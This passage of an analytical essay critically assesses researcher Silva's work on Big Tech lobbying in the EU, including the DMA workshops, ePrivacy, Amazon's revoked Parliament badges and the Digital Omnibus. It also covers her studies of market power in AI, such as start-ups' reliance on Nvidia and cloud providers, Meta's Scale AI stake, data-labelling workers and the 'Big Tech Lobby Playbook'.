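Almost three-quarters of the 388 came from outside the companies: 142 from law firms, 97 from lobby firms and 43 from trade associations. Some may appear several times, since one consultancy, Flint, lobbies for five of the six companies. People who registered for a public event also do not necessarily work on the law full-time, whereas the 80 officials are the permanent staff of the Commission's DMA unit. Comparing 388 with 80 therefore does not measure the gap in staff, though the researchers rightly point out that the unit must deal with all the gatekeepers at once, and the companies surely employ people on the DMA who never registered.

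### The missing disclosures

Silva and colleagues also argued that the network was hidden. The Commission had asked registrants to declare any affiliation with a gatekeeper, but on the list it released, hardly anyone outside the gatekeepers had done so. The researchers wrote that none of the eight Clifford Chance lawyers at Amazon's workshop had disclosed that their firm lobbied for Amazon, and that none of 263 registrations from lobby consultancies declared a link.

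After publication, the researchers learned that the Commission's list had left out the affiliation details of most participants. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association and one of the organisations they had accused, told them that it had declared its links to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta when it registered. On 17 December 2024 it gave them documents that they accepted as credible proof. They removed the reference to CCIA and said they would ask the Commission to explain the contradiction. In a correction at the top of the article, they blame the Commission's "misleading disclosure" and acknowledge that many registrants had declared their links, but maintain that "the conclusions of our research are still accurate".

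This is right about the number of links, which Silva and colleagues established from outside sources. The 21% therefore does not depend on what registrants told the Commission, but the charge of concealment did, and it no longer has reliable support. Some of the firms may have declared nothing, but it is impossible to tell from the list which ones. The researchers had reason to trust an official document. It is harder to defend leaving the article's accusations against individual law firms in place, and its summary still saying that most of the links were "undisclosed".

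Part of the criticism is based on what people said at the workshops, so the missing data do not affect it. Mike Sax of ACT, an app developers' association that gets half its budget from Apple, spoke at the Apple and Amazon workshops without mentioning who funds the group, according to the researchers. At the Amazon workshop, a scholar from the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether complying with the DMA was costly, and nobody mentioned that Amazon funds the centre. The centre did not answer the researchers' questions about its funding. These observations support the proposal that speakers declare conflicts of interest before they speak.

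Commission officials told the researchers that they used the affiliation details to decide who could attend in person, and that they had time for only limited checks. Where registrants had declared their links, the Commission had the information it needed but still let in some closely linked groups.

### The ePrivacy proposal

In articles for Social Europe, Silva turned from the size of the lobby to what it had achieved. Her strongest case was the ePrivacy regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2017 to update older rules on online tracking, cookies and the confidentiality of messages. Social Europe's *Facebook Files and ePrivacy lobbying expose the power of Big Tech* (2021) quotes a 2019 Google memo that came out in a US court case. Google wrote that it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the proposal, working behind the scenes with other companies. In an internal document,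 Amazon similarly took credit for denying the proposal broad support in the European Parliament.

Silva argued that the lobbying had worked mainly on national governments. MEPs had largely seen through it and agreed on a privacy-friendly position. The Council took four years to reach its own position, which was full of loopholes on matters such as data retention and cookie walls (which make people accept tracking to use a site). She wanted technology companies to lobby only in public hearings, where others could hold them to their claims, and governments to disclose their links to the industry.

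The memos are good evidence that the companies wanted delay and worked together to get it. They are weaker evidence of success, because lobbyists have a reason to tell their employers that a campaign worked. Silva contradicts part of Amazon's boast, saying that Parliament held out. Publishers and telecoms companies were also lobbying against the proposal. Her article includes no reply from Google or Amazon.

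The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. EDRi's *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025) blames pressure from advertising technology and telecoms companies, as well as member states that invoked national security. EDRi had campaigned for the proposal and is not neutral, but its explanation suggests that some governments had their own reasons to oppose it, which makes it difficult to say how much the companies contributed to the withdrawal.

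In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen existing rules on privacy and AI. LobbyControl and the Observatory found that it closely matched the industry's demands. They also found that 114 of the 138 attendees at the Commission's preparatory workshops came from companies and nine from civil society. Such a match is better evidence of influence than a spending total, but the Commission also had other reasons for the proposal, including Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which singled out data protection for deregulation.

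The Council did not simply follow the industry this time. In early 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, led a group of governments that tried to undo parts of the package. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) reports that by October, with Ireland in the chair and Germany in support, the Council had agreed on a position that restored many of those parts.

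### Barring Amazon's lobbyists

In Social Europe's *Amazon* (2024), Vranken, Roethig, Silva and Bank objected that the company lobbied Parliament while refusing to answer its questions. They wrote that Amazon had declined hearings on working conditions in 2021 and January 2024, and had cancelled a visit by MEPs to its warehouses in between. Yet it had nine meetings with MEPs in January 2024, one the day after the hearing it missed. More than 30 trade unions and civil society groups backed the employment committee's demand that Parliament withdraw the company's access badges.

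Within weeks, Parliament revoked 14 long-term access badges held by Amazon representatives. The company had been constantly unavailable on the dates requested and its approach was disrespectful, according to the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked*. Amazon said it was "very disappointed" and wanted to "engage constructively with policymakers", according to TechRadar's *Amazon lobbyists to be barred from European parliament*. The Observatory, LobbyControl and Silva's employer had also complained that Amazon's register entry understated its budget and omitted think-tank links. Amazon replied that it updated the entry in line with the guidelines, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon faces call for 'comprehensive' lobbying ban in European Parliament*.

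The campaigners then asked Parliament to extend the ban to organisations lobbying on Amazon's behalf. Silva said in a statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) that MEPs must not "open a side door for Amazon lobbyists and their intermediaries". The proposal follows from her work on the lobby network, but it would be hard to enforce. DigitalEurope represents many companies besides Amazon, and consultancies have several clients. A complete ban on these organisations would penalise their other members and clients, and a ban that applied only when they act for Amazon would rely on them to disclose it.

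The badge ban made access less convenient, but Amazon's own representatives could still meet MEPs. Euronews (2025) counted 66 meetings between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly about digital laws, infrastructure and competitiveness. Nineteen were listed as taking place in the Parliament, though some of these may have been online or with consultants.

The ban may have given Amazon a reason to cooperate, though not quickly. MEPs extended it in mid-2025 because the company had not sent its most senior executives to another hearing, The Brussels Times reported in *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*. Amazon took part in a hearing in January 2026. In March, Parliament's administration began the process of restoring the lobbyists' access badges, on condition that MEPs could complete a visit to the company's sites, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle,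 regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026).

Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026) reports that the MEPs made that visit in October. In a report they presented the following month, they described demanding conditions and a wide gap between the accounts of management and workers' representatives. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) reports that workers told the MEPs opaque algorithms kept raising performance targets, while Amazon's management denied monitoring individual employees.

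## Market power in AI and its political use

Losing its access badges did not affect Amazon's position in the European market. Its shops average 181 million users a month in the EU, while eBay, the nearest competitor, has fewer than 45 million, according to SOMO. Much of Silva's work at SOMO deals with this kind of market power.

Her 2023 study of Amazon's marketplace put sellers' service fees at €23.5 billion for 2022. Amazon books sellers' listing and delivery fees in one Luxembourg subsidiary and advertising income in nine national ones, so SOMO could add up each stream separately. Advertising brought in €5.4 billion in 2021, up from €0.3 billion in 2017. SOMO had to estimate how much of the 2021 figure came from independent sellers, at €2.75 billion, because Amazon doesn't report their advertising separately from that of big brands.

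Amazon replied that fee income rose because sellers sold more, with the number of products sold growing by 65% in the two years to 2021. Fee income grew by 85% over the same period, so if the two figures cover the same sellers, Amazon collected about 12% more per product sold. Some of that could come from higher product prices, since listing fees are a percentage of the price, or from more sellers buying Amazon's delivery service. Investigations in Italy and at EU level found that Amazon had pushed sellers into buying that service, so the second explanation doesn't excuse the company. Amazon also denied being dominant, saying that unhappy customers would "simply buy their products from the shop down the road". Silva answered that a seller who needs an online marketplace can't use the shop down the road instead.

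SOMO's 2025 *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* counts at least 191 purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from 2019 to the end of 2024. SOMO's *Big tech* page credits the work to Silva. The researchers merged four lists of deals, removed duplicates and checked each deal online, according to SOMO's *Big Tech M&A Tracker*. The title gives an average for the whole period, but purchases fell steeply, from about 40 a year up to 2022 to 13 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The count gives equal weight to Apple's purchase of a Swedish classical record label and Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard.

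Only seven of the 191 deals went through a Commission merger review. Most of the others did not have to be notified, because that duty depends on turnover and a promising start-up may have almost none. SOMO wants authorities to be able to call in smaller deals for review. It feared that even Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, would fall below the threshold. That deal did reach the Commission, but according to Çavuş in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, it was the only one of at least 25 acquisitions in 2025 to do so. Fifteen of the 25 involved AI.

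### Chokepoints in the AI value chain

During her AI fellowship, Silva looked for chokepoints, which matter because the few suppliers who control them can raise prices, set conditions or turn customers away. *The real winners of the AI Race* (Silva, 2025), published on 7 July, challenged the idea that start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral might break Big Tech's dominance.

She mapped the chips, computing infrastructure, data sources, data workers and capital used by each of the 12 most valuable start-ups developing generative AI models. The article focuses on chips, infrastructure and how the start-ups reach customers.

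Eleven of the 12 start-ups used Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market for AI chip design, partly because of CUDA, the software that developers use to get the most out of its hardware. Some also used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Cerebras, apparently as a supplement.

Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models. Training can take thousands of chips at once, and most start-ups rent them from a cloud provider. Together, the three companies spent €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment from 2015 to 2024. That total presumably includes Amazon's warehouses, but SOMO found from the companies' annual reports that AI chips and data centres drove most of the recent increase.

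Nine start-ups sold their models through the same three companies' cloud platforms. To show how this affects customers, Silva cites the European Parliament, which chose Anthropic's Claude to search its historical archives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Parliament could choose only from models on Amazon's cloud, because the EU institutions had a procurement agreement with Amazon.

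The three start-ups outside these platforms are hardly a healthy alternative. Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon most of Adept's. The third, Germany's Aleph Alpha, avoided Big Tech apart from Nvidia but gave up on building large models.

### Using a supplier and depending on one

Silva concludes that the start-ups are "highly dependent" on Big Tech, but her three counts show only that they use the same suppliers. To be dependent, they would also have to find it very difficult or expensive to leave, which the counts don't measure. She also doesn't give the share of each start-up's computing or income that comes through Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

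The count of ten start-ups that "rely" on Big Tech's infrastructure is also broad. It must include at least one of the three that Silva says tried alternatives to renting from Big Tech. One of those three, Elon Musk's xAI, had its own Nvidia chips and supplemented them with cloud services from Amazon and Oracle. Hugging Face trained one model on a French public supercomputer and another on Amazon's infrastructure.

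Her evidence about contracts is better. Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI barred OpenAI from using any other cloud provider. The two later renegotiated, but in July 2025 OpenAI could still use another provider only if Microsoft turned the work down. Çavuş adds that OpenAI was in talks that year to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, for $3 billion. The deal reportedly collapsed because OpenAI would have had to share Windsurf's technology with Microsoft, which refused to make an exception. Google then hired Windsurf's leading staff and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. If those reports are right, OpenAI's contract with a supplier kept it from making an acquisition it wanted.

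The renegotiation can also be read as a sign that the customer had some bargaining power, since it got better terms. Cloud companies compete to host models, too. Microsoft hosted models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a competitor of its partner OpenAI, and agreed to host xAI's models while Musk was suing Microsoft. Both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which probably gives it more bargaining power than a single backer would. Anthropic told SOMO that Amazon's $8 billion investment was a separate agreement from the one giving Amazon's customers early access to its models.

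Silva thought that only small projects or "start-ups owned by the world's richest man" could build their own infrastructure. This was too narrow even in mid-2025. S&P Global, a financial data company, pointed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and to Mistral's plans for its own computing infrastructure, which the French government supported. Such projects reduce a company's need for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not necessarily for Nvidia, whose chips xAI also uses in its data centre.

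By February 2026 the leading AI developers had committed to several years of spending on computing power, energy and data centres, which S&P Global (2026) put at multiples of even their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts. Contracts of that size tie a developer to its suppliers, but they also expose the suppliers to heavy losses if the developer can't pay. S&P Global also found that nine of 14 former front-runners among generative AI companies had stalled. Silva's description therefore fits the weaker start-ups better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have become large enough for their suppliers to need them, and the finding about chips has held up better than the one about cloud computing.

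### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A month before the start-up study came out, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on "superintelligence".

In *The next big power grab in AI*, Silva and Çavuş called on the British and German competition authorities to block Meta's purchase of a 49% stake in Scale. They argued that Meta would gain influence over a supplier its competitors used and could let Scale's service to them get worse. They also objected to bringing together a company that profiles people for advertising and a military contractor, and expected no improvement for Scale's workers, many of whom had complained of low pay and sudden account closures. They thought Meta had probably stopped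 at 49% to avoid merger control. British and German law lets authorities act when a buyer gains significant influence, even if the purchase would not meet stricter tests of ownership.

They based their case on press reports and a comparison with Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which had also looked harmless at first. They had no direct evidence of what Meta planned to do with Scale. American campaigners made a similar argument, and Public Citizen called Scale's data services a "critical chokepoint".

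The reaction of Meta's rivals suggests that Scale was not a chokepoint. According to *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), Google and others quickly cut ties with Scale and turned to other data companies. Google reportedly feared that Meta would learn about its plans, so the worry about Meta's influence was real, but customers can't leave a chokepoint within days. Silva herself later described the market as highly fragmented, with almost 500 companies collecting and labelling data.

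A month after Meta's investment, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities" and that it "remains an independent company". But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while working for Meta, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), Scale's law firm. Çavuş later listed the investment among the deals that can have large effects without a traditional merger review.

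### Who employs the data workers

Silva returned in her March 2026 article to data workers, who label and clean the material that AI models learn from and increasingly test the finished systems. AI companies rarely say who does this work. Silva used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 intermediaries that supply it to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These are minimum figures because she could find only publicly available information.

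Her evidence on working conditions is uneven. Workers for several suppliers have reported low pay, insecure contracts and exposure to disturbing content. For a systematic comparison, she relied on Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their labour standards. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30, and all four scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, but none guaranteed a living wage. Silva sees "a clear pattern" in these results, but four companies are weak evidence about the other 26.

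Silva makes a stronger case about technology companies' power over their suppliers than the start-up study did, because she has a figure for how much one company depends on another and an example of what happened when the contract ended. Some suppliers get between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client, while the technology companies spread their work across many suppliers. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had helped train the model now called Gemini. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 employees and $13.5 million in costs.

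Some Appen workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour the year before. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't prove that higher pay was the reason.

Silva holds the technology companies responsible because, besides buying the work, they have invested in Scale and at least nine other data companies, and they recommend suppliers to other customers through their cloud marketplaces. Amazon says it screens those suppliers for security, but Silva found no sign that it checks labour conditions. Amazon answered that its standards require all suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Appen said it had introduced rates at or above local minimum wages. Scale called Fairwork's scoring "overly subjective" and said its contributors were independent contractors who chose their own hours. Silva wants the companies to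 name their suppliers, which would at least let outsiders check such replies.

### The Big Tech Lobby Playbook

In February 2026 Silva brought her two subjects together in a series on how the companies turn market power into political power. Silva and Norigami (2026), in *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, drew on case studies from Australia, Brazil, the EU, India, Kenya and the United States. The researchers interviewed advocates, activists and academics and studied hundreds of official documents, leaks and press reports, according to an article on the website Bot Populi. They found six strategies:

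1. Control the narrative, above all by presenting regulation as a threat to innovation.
2. Create an echo chamber of trade associations, think tanks and consultancies that repeat the message.
3. Weaponise the companies' own platforms against a proposed law.
4. Never stop lobbying, even after a law has passed, and challenge it in court.
5. "Play the Trump card" by getting the US government to threaten tariffs.
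6. Repeat globally whatever has worked in one country.

The word "playbook" comes from studies of how the tobacco industry fought public health laws. SOMO adds that tobacco companies had copied the oil industry. The comparison with tobacco fits the second and fourth strategies, which any rich industry can use. It fits the first less well, because governments want the growth that technology companies promise and SOMO concedes that the companies' story contains "elements of truth".

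SOMO's boldest claim about the third strategy is that control of global communication infrastructure gives the companies an advantage that "no other business sector has ever had", not even the old media empires. Silva's article on Australia is a good test of this claim.

### Australia's news code

In 2019 Australia's competition authority found that news outlets depended on Google and Facebook for readers and could not negotiate fair payment from them. The government drafted a code to make the platforms bargain with the outlets. SOMO's *Australia* recounts that in August 2020 Google, the main search engine for 94% of Australians, put a warning about the code on its search page. Google claimed that the code could hand users' data to news companies and endanger its free services. The authority called this "misinformation". Google later threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

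Facebook carried out its own threat on 18 February 2021, days before the final vote, by blocking news in Australia. It also blocked pages of state health departments, the weather bureau and domestic violence centres, during the bushfire season and the first Covid-19 vaccinations. Facebook said this was an accident, but according to a whistleblower's leak it had made the ban broad on purpose. Within a week the government amended the bill, and Facebook restored the news. The amendments allowed platforms to make voluntary deals with publishers instead of facing an automatic duty to negotiate, and gave them 30 days' notice before the government imposed that duty.

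The timing of those amendments is hard to explain without the blackout. Still, the code became law, and publishers could get paid under it. SOMO's *Brazil*, also by Silva, therefore goes too far in saying that the companies managed to "derail legislation" in Australia.

Newspaper owners have always been able to campaign against laws in their own pages, but switching off a service that health departments and emergency charities use to reach the public is much closer to something only these companies can do. The claim fits Google and Meta, which run the platforms in question, better than Microsoft or Amazon. Others have documented the same behaviour. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that technology companies had used their platforms against such laws in Australia, Canada, Brazil and the US. Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe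 Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby* describes a Google playbook for stopping media payment laws in three of those countries.

Silva's other Australian examples are weaker. The government's 2023 position on privacy law was a compromise, with new rights to sue companies but no right to opt out of targeted advertising. The government also proposed mandatory safety rules for high-risk AI in 2024 and dropped them by the end of 2025. Google, OpenAI and several trade associations had warned that strict rules would slow the country's growth, and Microsoft had paid for some of the research they cited. This shows that officials heard what the industry wanted, but not that the lobbying changed their minds.

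Silva also wrote the articles on Brazil and India. In Brazil, Google put a warning against a disinformation bill on its homepage the day before a planned vote in 2023. The vote did not take place, and the bill died the following year. A child protection law passed in 2025 despite similar lobbying, because a viral video had made the public too angry for the companies to reframe the debate. According to SOMO, India, with its huge market, had dealt with the companies on more equal terms until it tried to limit their monopoly power.

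### Replies from the organisations

No Big Tech company responded to the series, but ten of the organisations it discussed did. The Australian Information Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, said its views on privacy reflected "shared perspectives" rather than advocacy for particular members. DIGI, another association, gave a substantive reason for opposing the proposed definition of high-risk AI, saying it would have caught harmless uses such as customer service chatbots.

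The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that had attacked the Digital Markets Act, was angrier. It called the suggestion that funding shaped its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had criticised large technology companies too. SOMO replied that a funded group may sincerely believe its analysis, but that companies choose to fund it because the analysis mostly suits them. The reply answers ITIF without accusing it of dishonesty. It also means that we can learn little from the funding about whether ITIF's arguments are right.

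Former employees of ACT, an app developers' association funded by Apple, told Bloomberg that Apple dominated the group's positions behind the scenes. ACT said any suggestion that sponsors had "input or authority" over its positions was false. It dismissed the report as the work of one former employee paid to make false accusations, although Bloomberg had cited four former employees.
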